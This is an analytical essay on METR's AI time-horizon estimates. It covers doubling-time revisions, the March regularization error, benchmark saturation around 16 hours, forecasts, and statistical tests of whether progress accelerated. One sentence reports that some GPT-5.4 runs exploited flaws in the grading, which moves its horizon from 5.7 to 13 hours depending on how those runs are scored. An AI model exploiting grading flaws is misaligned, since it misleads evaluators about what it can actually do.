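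An error of that size has little effect on the doubling time. Lowering Opus 4.5's horizon by 15% lengthens it from 134 to 136 days. If the horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were all 1.5 times too long, the doubling time would be 147 days, which would undo a little under half of the revision. The error METR corrected in March also made the trend line too steep, because it tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the horizons of the same three models by the full 20% gives a doubling time of 141 days.

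Thomas Kwa argued in METR's January note that even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much, because task lengths vary by a factor of about 10,000. This is a good defense of the trend since 2019, but a weaker one for the trend since 2023, over which horizons grew only about 80-fold.

There is some evidence that tasks with estimated times behave differently from those with measured times. Zhao used repeated runs to study whether an agent's risk of failure per minute of human time rises over the course of a task. Under the analysis's assumptions, the risk rose for nine of ten frontier models on the full enlarged suite, but the result was not statistically clear for any of the ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured times. Having fewer tasks makes any effect harder to detect, but the central estimates also differed between the two groups. Zhao suggests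 that errors in the times or differences in the kinds of task could be responsible, but could not tell which. Although the analysis does not measure the doubling time, it is a reason not to treat the two groups as interchangeable.

### New tasks, same models

The comparison uses the same models, so the drop from 165 to 131 days is not evidence that AI progress sped up between the two estimates. Horizons grew faster after 2023 than over the whole period from 2019 on both suites, which shows that the faster pace was not peculiar to the original tasks. The new interval of 107 to 161 days also excludes the long-run doubling time of 196 days. This is only a partial replication, since two thirds of the tasks in the enlarged suite were already in the original one.

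The revision also shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. Changing about a third of the suite, together with the software, shortened the estimated doubling time by 34 days. The old estimate of 165 days lies just outside the new interval, though it is uncertain too. METR deliberately looked for long tasks instead of drawing new ones at random, so a bootstrap interval does not necessarily cover a change like this.

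Over shorter periods, the new suite can reverse a conclusion. The pairs of releases that seemed to show the pace doubling during 2025 now show it slowing down:

| Pair | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | 197 days | 137 days |
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 101 days | 188 days |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 56% on the enlarged task suite, more than that of o3 or Opus 4.5. The new estimates put the pace from o3 to GPT-5 at about four and a half months per doubling, close to the rate since 2023, although GPT-5 had looked like a disappointment in August 2025.

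### The claim of tenfold growth a year

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the new estimates that horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It uses a doubling time of 3.5 months, the midpoint between two fits that gave three and four months. At that rate, models would reach horizons of about six months by early 2028, though the post forecasts a slowdown before then.

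The post describes the four-month doubling time as a fit to models from 2024 and 2025, and the three-month doubling time as a fit to models from 2025 alone. Both fits probably start a year earlier, in 2023 and 2024. METR's estimate for models since 2023 is 131 days (4.3 months), and the refit from GPT-4o onward gives 96 days (3.2 months). The four 2025 models in the table of horizons give 120 days, which is slower than the post's three months and is based on very few points.

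Tenfold growth therefore falls between two estimates with different starting dates. METR's estimate since 2023 implies sevenfold growth, with tenfold near the fast end of its interval. The estimate since 2024 implies almost fourteenfold growth, but it starts at GPT-4o's low point. According to the post, the result could be an artifact of METR's tasks, which only cover coding, an area AI developers concentrate on. As a check, the post cites an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, whose growth rate also roughly doubled in early 2024.

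In the discussion below the post, the main objection was that the 80% time horizon had not kept up. One commenter saw three phases in it: stagnation after GPT-4, a rapid rise, and a return to the earlier slope after o3. The published horizons support this description, but the 50% horizon has similar phases:

| Period | Doubling time, 50% horizon | Doubling time, 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March) to GPT-4o | about 2 years | about 2 years |
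| GPT-4o to o3 | 78 days | 73 days |
| o3 to Opus 4.5 | 158 days | 275 days |

Another participant passed on a friend's suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, since they had also grown much faster than in the past. METR found that this can happen when a strong model occasionally fails very easy tasks, because the fitted curve becomes too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Someone replied in the thread that the suggestion could be right, but that the 50% horizon showed no equally clear slowdown and a few more models were needed to tell.

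The slowdown also depends heavily on o3. If o3's 80% horizon of 24 minutes is an overestimate, growth was slower before o3 than it appears, and faster afterward. Over the whole period from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled every 98 days on average and the 80% horizon every 102 days.

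## February to May 2026: horizons too long to measure well

In early 2026, METR's enlarged task suite became too easy to measure the newest models well. On February 20, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered the estimate to about 12 hours on March 3 after correcting an error in its curve fit. On May 8, it added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It also posted a notice that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

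| Model | Developer | Added in 2026 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 4 | 5.9 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | February 20 | 5.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 20 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 10 | 5.7 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | April 15 | under 16 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | May 8 | at least 16 hours |

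The first three values include the March correction. For example, the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 6.5 hours before the correction, according to Aigazine's *OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex hits 6.5-hour task success horizon per METR analysis*.

OpenAI's three models have almost the same horizon, so all the growth in the record after December comes from Anthropic's two. Horizons doubled in 55 days from GPT-5.2 (December 11) to Opus 4.6 (February 5), but did not grow from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex, which also came out in February.

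GPT-5.4's time horizon also depends heavily on how METR scores runs that exploit flaws in the grading. Smith reported on the news site gentic.news that the horizon is 5.7 hours if these runs count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, and 13 hours if they count as successes.

### The regularization error

The error was in the regularization, the penalty on steep curves. Until March 3, METR chose each model's h and β to maximize

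C × (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood is the weighted sum over tasks given earlier and C was 10. The penalty grows with β, so it made every curve a little flatter than the data alone would. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A flatter curve still has to match the model's average success rate over all the tasks. It therefore pivots around a point among the tasks instead of sliding sideways. Suppose the pivot is at one hour, and the penalty lowers β from 0.60 to 0.55:

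| Success rate on one-hour tasks | Horizon, β = 0.60 | Horizon, β = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (weak model) | 6.0 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 80% (strong model) | 10.1 hours | 12.4 hours |

The strong model's curve falls from 80% to 50% to the right of the pivot, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore inflated the longest horizons most, as Alexander Barry reports in the March note for METR. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about 17%.

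### Why the intervals widen near the ceiling

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 hours, less than half the estimate, to 66 hours, 5.5 times the estimate.

Tasks near a model's 50% point provide the most information about its horizon, because the model often succeeds and often fails on them. A critique on LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, points out that Opus 4.6 succeeds 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

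Few tasks remain beyond that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counted 19 tasks that METR estimates take people more than eight hours. (The 31 tasks of eight hours or more include some estimated at exactly eight.) Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once in six runs, and four of them in all six.

With so little data at the far end, the fit has to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and the result depends on β. Suppose a model succeeds on 75% of two-hour tasks, close to what the fitted curve gives for Opus 4.6. Its odds there are 3 to 1, so its horizon is

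h = 2 hours × 3^(1/β)

A β of 0.6 gives a horizon of 12.5 hours. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the horizon to 31 hours, while raising β to 0.8 only lowers it to 7.9 hours, which is why the interval is lopsided. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of succeeding at a two-hour task, so changing β doesn't change its estimated horizon.

As with Opus 4.5 on the original suite, some bootstrap samples leave out most of the long tasks that the model fails. The curves fitted to those samples cross 50% far beyond the longest task, which takes about 30 hours. Joel Becker of METR told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

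On an ordinary benchmark, confidence intervals shrink as scores bunch up just below 100%, so a saturated test can look very precise. The intervals for time horizons widen instead. Cotra considers this an advantage, since uncertainty about a model's ability should grow when the test has no tasks left that the model fails.

### How much the analysis itself matters

Barry's note tests how far reasonable changes to the method would move the results. Opus 4.6 is the most sensitive model because it is closest to the edge of the suite:

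| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First estimate, with the penalty | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected estimate | 12 hours |
| All runs on tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in the task times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

All of these lie inside the published interval, but every change after the correction also lowers the estimate.

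**Failures on easy tasks.** Oddly, removing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks reduces its 50% horizon by three hours. A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on one-minute tasks, so even rare failures there flatten the fitted curve, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. The flatter curve implies a success rate of about 86% on a 32-minute task, well below the 94% that the model achieves on tasks of roughly that length. Removing the easy failures also nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

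The original method estimates a separate slope, β, for each model. Barry tried pulling each model's β toward the average and found that the stronger the pull, the better the predictions for unseen tasks. At the limit, all models share a single β.

To compare the two versions, Barry left out one task family at a time, fitted the curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The shared-slope version had the lowest error of the methods tested. Its β is about 0.84, judging by the ratio of its 50% and 80% horizons, while Opus 4.6's own β is about 0.6. The steeper curve brings the 50% point closer to the data, which is the reverse of the flattening effect.

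With a shared slope, every model has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so both horizons must double at the same rate. The apparent slowdown of the 80% horizon relative to the 50% one after o3 may therefore be mostly noise in the individual slope estimates. The better predictions show that the suite is too small to estimate each model's slope well, but they don't prove that all models have the same slope.

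Barry estimated how noise in the task times affects the horizons by adding more noise, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The adjustment lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but has little effect on models before Opus 4.5. The adjustment is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the change in Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from zero to a 150% increase.

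About 15% of the tasks in the suite are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, mainly because Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task its success rate was 100%, compared with zero for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the gains are real. Even so, a handful of tasks can greatly affect the newest model's result.

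### Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview during a limited period in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR said it could still recognize a much more capable model, but that results in this range were too unstable for precise comparisons or for extrapolating a trend.

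Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6, but its interval is narrower and has a lower upper end. The upper ends of these intervals are evidently a poor guide to which model is better.

The result is also hard to date. Barry commented on LessWrong that the early version seemed notably less capable than the one Anthropic launched on April 7, so the measurement may understate what the launched model could do.

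Others tried to estimate Mythos Preview's horizon from different benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It fits a straight line between this score and the logarithm of METR's horizons, with an R² above 0.99. The line predicts 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7, the next model in METR's queue. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses the same kind of score and converts the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 87 hours, more than twice the other estimate for Mythos Preview. Both estimates assume that the relationship between score and horizon continues beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

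Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers could take that much time off work. A METR researcher replied to *You're gonna need a bigger boat* that money was not the only obstacle. METR and Epoch AI had built a set of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but models could do some of them before the set was finished. In May, METR was still developing methods with longer tasks, according to The Decoder.

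### What these models do to the slope

The two Anthropic models have the least certain horizons, and they also have the most leverage on the fitted trend because they are at the end of the date range. The table shows how the doubling time changes when a fit includes them. These new calculations use METR's January horizons for models up to GPT-5 and corrected values from Opus 4.5 onward, and they treat Mythos Preview's horizon as exactly 16 hours.

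| Last model in the fit | Since March 2023, equal weights | Since March 2023, weighted | Since February 2025, equal weights | Since February 2025, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 132 days | 132 days | 128 days | 128 days |
| Opus 4.6 | 126 days | 130 days | 115 days | 122 days |
| Mythos Preview | 123 days | 127 days | 111 days | 116 days |

The weighted fits give less influence to uncertain horizons. Each model's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its interval's width, measured in doublings. Earlier models' intervals typically span two doublings, one in each direction, and these models get a weight of 1. Opus 4.6's interval spans 3.6 doublings, so its weight is (2 / 3.6)², or about 0.3. Mythos Preview's spans 2.7, for a weight of about 0.55.

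Neither kind of weighting is clearly right. Equal weights give the newest models as much influence as the others, even though the suite measures them poorly. Uncertainty-based weights probably reduce their influence too much, because part of each interval comes from task errors that all the models share, and these affect the slope less than independent errors do. Models also differ from the trend for reasons other than measurement error, and measuring horizons more precisely would not remove those differences.

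Including both models shortens the doubling time in the fit since 2023 by only nine days with equal weights and five with uncertainty-based weights. The regularization error had even less effect, since putting Opus 4.6 back at 14.5 hours changes the equal-weight result from 126 to 125 days.

The fit since February 2025 is much more fragile. With Opus 4.6 as the last model, moving its horizon from one end of its interval to the other changes the doubling time as follows:

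| Opus 4.6's horizon | Fit since March 2023 | Fit since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 133 days | 147 days |
| 12 hours | 126 days | 115 days |
| 66 hours | 113 days | 79 days |

The noise-adjusted horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes would give a doubling time of 131 days in the shorter fit, slightly longer than the 128 days without Opus 4.6. The apparent speed-up in early 2026 therefore disappears under one of Barry's reasonable alternatives. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

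Treating "at least 16 hours" as 16 hours introduces the opposite error, making the doubling time look too long. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 40.3 hours, the doubling time since 2023 would be 117 days instead of 123, and at 87 hours it would be 112. In May, METR also had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, xAI's Grok 4.3 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a better model may be missing from the record.

### A forecast overtaken in two months

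On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the longest time horizon METR had reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, as a median estimate. Cotra's 20th percentile was 15 hours, and the 80th was around 40 hours, which Cotra expected to be too long for METR to measure accurately.

The forecast started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. Two doublings a year would make that 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the pace had increased. The footnotes to Cotra's March post on Planned Obsolescence compare what different trends would have predicted:

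| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | about 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had taken the four-month trend seriously but chose a median much closer to the long-run prediction. In March, she wrote that using only the previous year's data would probably have worked better.

By March 5, Cotra considered the January forecast much too low and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them. Opus 4.6 had reached a horizon of about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take that number literally, but gave weight to the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved at least once. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C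 compiler.

Cotra's other reason is that very long tasks may be easier to divide than shorter ones. A team can split a month-long project into parts, whereas one person has to debug a single fault from start to finish. If most long projects can be split this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to do much larger ones in pieces, and horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

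The size of the revision the data justified depends on Opus 4.6's true horizon. The model was released 329 days before the end of the year. If its horizon was 12 hours, horizons would have to double every 108 days to reach 100 hours by year-end, which is about the pace of 2025. Reaching only 24 hours would mean slowing to one doubling in 11 months. But if the shared-slope estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes is right, doubling every 216 days would be enough to reach 24 hours. That is almost exactly the old seven-month trend, so Cotra's January median would still be a reasonable forecast for someone who expected the long-run pace to return.

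## Statistical tests of whether progress accelerated

The doubling times so far come from straight lines fitted to periods that someone chose, often after seeing the data. A more formal test compares several shapes for the whole trend. On a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time gives a straight line, the main candidates are:

- one steady exponential, or a single straight line since 2019
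- a break to a steeper exponential, or two straight lines that meet at some date
- a one-time jump, or two parallel lines with the later one higher, so that the doubling time stays the same
- continuous steepening, or a curve such as a parabola, along which each doubling takes less time than the last

As with o3, distinguishing a jump from a break requires several later releases. Distinguishing a break from continuous steepening requires data from long before and long after the change, to show whether the growth rate also changed at other times. METR has little data from either period because it has measured only three models from before 2023 and its enlarged suite became too easy in early 2026.

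### The four shapes fitted to METR's horizons

The next table compares the four shapes on 14 models: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the 11 models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 that METR measured on both suites. This is a new calculation. It uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for which lower values are better:

BIC = n × log(RSS / n) + k × log n

Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted curve, and k is the number of parameters. The last term penalizes extra parameters because adding them always reduces RSS. The date of a break or jump counts as one parameter.

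| Shape | Parameters | BIC above the best, enlarged suite | BIC above the best, original suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2 | 23 | 10 |
| One-time jump | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Parabola | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Broken line | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The single line does worst on both suites. A difference of 10 points would correspond to odds of about 150 to 1 if the models' errors were independent, but they are not. Searching for the best break date also gives the broken line more freedom to fit the data than one ordinary parameter would.

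A broken line and a parabola fit the data from the original task suite about equally well, but the broken line fits much better on the enlarged suite. On both suites, the best-fitting break falls at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The doubling time drops from 227 to 125 days on the original suite and from 251 to 97 days on the enlarged one. The change is larger on the enlarged suite mainly because GPT-4's horizon is shorter there.

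Models released after Opus 4.5 provide a better test, since they played no part in these fits. The following predictions come from the fits to the enlarged suite:

| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line | 2.2 hours | 2.7 hours | 3.4 hours |
| One-time jump | 3.5 hours | 4.2 hours | 5.0 hours |
| Parabola | 5.2 hours | 7.4 hours | 10.9 hours |
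| Broken line | 8.0 hours | 11.9 hours | 18.4 hours |
| Measured by METR | 5.9 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

The single line and the jump both predict time horizons that are too short. Their predictions for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview fall below the lower ends of METR's intervals, 5.3 and 8.5 hours. The broken line is closest for the two Anthropic models, and the parabola is closest for GPT-5.2. But METR's alternative analyses put Opus 4.6 at 7 to 9 hours, which is closer to the parabola's prediction. These results favor a lasting acceleration over a one-time jump, but they do not show whether it was sudden or gradual.

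### Epoch AI's broken-line test

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own multi-benchmark score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that meet on that date, then chose the date with the best least-squares fit.

The best-fitting date for the break was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a 1.85-fold speed-up. The broken line also had a lower BIC than a single line, with a difference equivalent to odds of 5.7 to 1 in its favor. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the broken line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

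Odds of 5.7 to 1 are moderate evidence, and the conclusion they support depends on the odds someone starts with. One commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post that ran its own broken-line test, suggested starting with odds of perhaps 4 to 1 in favor of a single line. Epoch AI's result would turn those into odds of only about 1.4 to 1 in favor of a break.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, also found a break in April 2024, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterward. That fell just short of the paper's own threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration. The two results do not independently confirm each other, because both come from the same kind of index.

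Epoch AI found a later and smaller break in METR's horizons, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. That is equivalent to the doubling time falling from seven months to five. The break is probably later and smaller mainly because Epoch's data gives some models the release dates of later versions. GPT-3.5 is dated September 2023, after GPT-4, and GPT-4o is dated November 2024, after both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With those dates neither model sets a record, so the fit leaves out two low points that would have made the bend sharper. GPT-2 is dated November 2019 instead of February, which makes the early part of the line steeper.

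*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the break in METR's data in February or March 2024, but the date varies considerably depending on which models are included. When the author re-estimated the date several thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, 90% of the results fell between the beginning of 2023 and mid-May 2024, when GPT-4o came out.

The estimated break date also depends on where the data begin. If the 14-model fit above starts with GPT-4 instead of GPT-2, the best break moves from May to February 2024, and the line before it is flat because both versions of GPT-4 have a horizon of 4 minutes on the enlarged suite. A test that starts in 2023 therefore mostly detects the end of the stall after GPT-4. Showing that progress is also faster than it was before the stall requires data from models released before 2023.

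### Four measures and eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader comparison. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on the enlarged suite
- an index of mathematical ability, built from several sets of mathematics problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools

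Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with one break, a parabola and a hyperbola that becomes infinite on a particular date. Another used separate lines for reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and all other models.

Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts instead of by a penalty such as BIC. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measured the curve's prediction error on models released in the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. Curves with too many parameters forecast badly, so this method needs no separate penalty.

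Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. In that fit, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On any single measure, though, several steepening curves forecast almost as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

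Epoch AI tested whether its result depended on its choice of models by repeating the analysis with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead of only record-setters. It also used daily values so that periods with many releases would not count for more. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. This may be because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. But the benchmark includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models were released, so the test could easily have missed a change.

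The three measures that show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics tasks, whose answers a computer can check. Developers have concentrated on these areas because automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes and failures. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The agreement between the three measures is therefore good evidence that the acceleration was not limited to METR's tasks, but it does little to show that progress also accelerated in other kinds of work.

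Epoch AI's update, based on data from September 1, 2026, found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models between March 2023 and February 2025. The gain among reasoning models was linear. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5, close to the fitted line's 162.0, and no later model in the data had beaten it. If growth were continuously accelerating, recent models should be increasingly far above a straight line, but on this index they were not.

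In Epoch AI's published trend values for mid-September 2024, the line for reasoning models was about 4.7 points above the other line, a jump equal to roughly nine months of progress at the older rate. But the older rate is low because progress stalled between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the best score rose by only 0.3 points. The earlier test, which used data from December 2021 onward, found a slope of 8.3 points a year before the break instead of 6, and so a smaller speed-up.

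A more basic objection to measuring acceleration on an index like the ECI is that the spacing of its points comes from the statistical model, so a different model could stretch the scale and remove the apparent acceleration. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Time horizons avoid part of this problem because they are measured in human time, but treating each doubling as an equal amount of progress is still an assumption.

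Progress on a different ability can also speed up at a different date. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose research experiments compared with human experts, expressed as a multiplier on computing power. It uses a Chow test, which checks whether separate lines before and after a given date fit much better than one line, and runs the test at every model release date with at least three models on each side. The strongest break was at GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than a year later than the breaks described above. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3 months after it (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months).

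### Smooth curves that fit equally well

The statistician Jonas Moss reached a more skeptical conclusion in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). Moss fitted four smooth curves to the results from the enlarged suite, which then ended with GPT-5.2: a straight line, a parabola, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well.

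METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon, then fits a trend to those horizons. Moss did both in one step using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the AI models are the test-takers and the tasks are the questions. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes humans, plus a random term, and each model's ability depends on its release date, plus a random term.

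With a straight line, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. This agrees with METR's 131 days. The other curves have no single doubling time, and they lead to very different forecasts:

| Shape | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | Average doubling time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | 4.4 months |
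| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | 2.7 months |
| Parabola | November 2027 | December 2029 | 2.4 months |

The last column is a new calculation. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches either horizon.

The power-law fit somewhat favored a steepening trend, and Moss concluded that the data did not support growth slower than exponential. Moss also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date barely differed from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

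METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR had data going back to GPT-2, and that some of the curves would probably not fit the earlier trend. Kwa guessed that a straight line or a slightly steepening power law would fit best over the whole period. Moss then added the older models and again found little difference between the four curves, but noted that the data had a visible kink that a single smooth trend "struggles with". Moss had considered adding a broken line with a break around o1, but left it out of the first version for lack of early data and out of the second because the fits took too long to run.

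Moss's result does not contradict the tests that favor a break, because Moss compared smooth curves only with one another. That comparison tests whether growth is steepening now, not whether it sped up in 2024.

The comparison may also have had little power to distinguish the curves. Moss scored them by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. If these are single task results, as is usual with this score, the shape of the trend makes little difference to the score. GPT-5's result on one task is easy to predict from its results on all the others, whatever curve connects GPT-5 to older models. Leaving out whole models, as Epoch AI did, tests the trend more directly.

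*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why no finite amount of data can show whether time horizons will become infinite on a particular date. Growth is faster than exponential if the rate of increase rises more than in proportion to the current level. In the simplest case, the rate equals the level raised to a power above 1, and the level becomes infinite on a particular date. But growth can also be faster than exponential without the level ever becoming infinite, as when the logarithm of the horizon follows a parabola. The outcome depends on how growth behaves at all future levels, which no finite stretch of data covers.

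The opposite hypothesis is that growth is about to slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fits two S-shaped curves to METR's data, one for the abilities of base models and one for reasoning. On this account, progress in base models began to slow just after the release of o1-preview in September 2024. The paper attributes most of the gains since then to reasoning and predicts that these will soon slow too, so that horizons level off.

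The paper notes that its curve and METR's are not directly comparable, because the two fits minimize different kinds of error. Later models have not shown a plateau. The longest measured horizon rose from about 6 hours in December to at least 16 hours in May, and the ECI kept rising linearly until June. A later plateau is still possible.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The speed-up of 2024 happened in a range where horizons are hard to interpret. Using results from 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely get harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. The longest horizon on the enlarged suite crossed most of that range between March 2023 and December 2024, rising from 4 to 38 minutes.

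METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve (a spline) that can level off but never fall, and they used the same curve for all models. METR had suggested something similar in its January note, but its own attempt used a separate curve for each model and did not improve the predictions. Both versions of Nguyen and Fithian's model predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did on all 12 of their accuracy scores. Much of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

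Steady progress can look like a burst if difficulty rises slowly with task length over some range. Suppose AI ability improves at a constant rate and horizons normally double every seven months, but difficulty rises only a quarter as fast for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long as it does elsewhere. That range covers 3.9 doublings, but crossing it takes only about as much improvement as one ordinary doubling. Horizons would go from 2 to 30 minutes in about seven months, doubling every 1.8 months, and then return to the old pace.

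This pattern is a one-time jump, so it can be checked against the models that came afterward. The table splits the trend by range, using the enlarged suite from GPT-4 onward and the original horizons for the two older models:

| Models | Horizons | Days | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 2.4 to 36 seconds | 1,125 | 3.9 | 288 days |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (March) | 36 seconds to 4 minutes | 364 | 2.7 | 133 days |
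| GPT-4 (March) to o1 | 4 to 38 minutes | 632 | 3.2 | 195 days |
| o1 to Opus 4.5 | 38 minutes to 5 h 20 min | 354 | 3.1 | 115 days |

The periods in the first and last rows exclude the flat stretch, and horizons grew about 2.5 times as fast in the last period as in the first. The exact ratio is uncertain because GPT-3.5's horizon is a rough estimate. If that horizon were twice as long, the first period's doubling time would be 229 days, still about twice the last period's. The flat stretch therefore cannot explain the faster pace since the end of 2024.

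It could still have exaggerated the burst of growth within 2024. Horizons doubled every 77 days from GPT-4o in May to o1 in December, and most of that growth was inside the flat range. If it did exaggerate the burst, the estimated date and sharpness of the break are less reliable than the difference in pace between the early and recent models.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results suggests that METR's published horizons are only slightly exaggerated. They also estimated each model's ability directly, as a single number on the same scale as task difficulty. After rescaling, these abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do.

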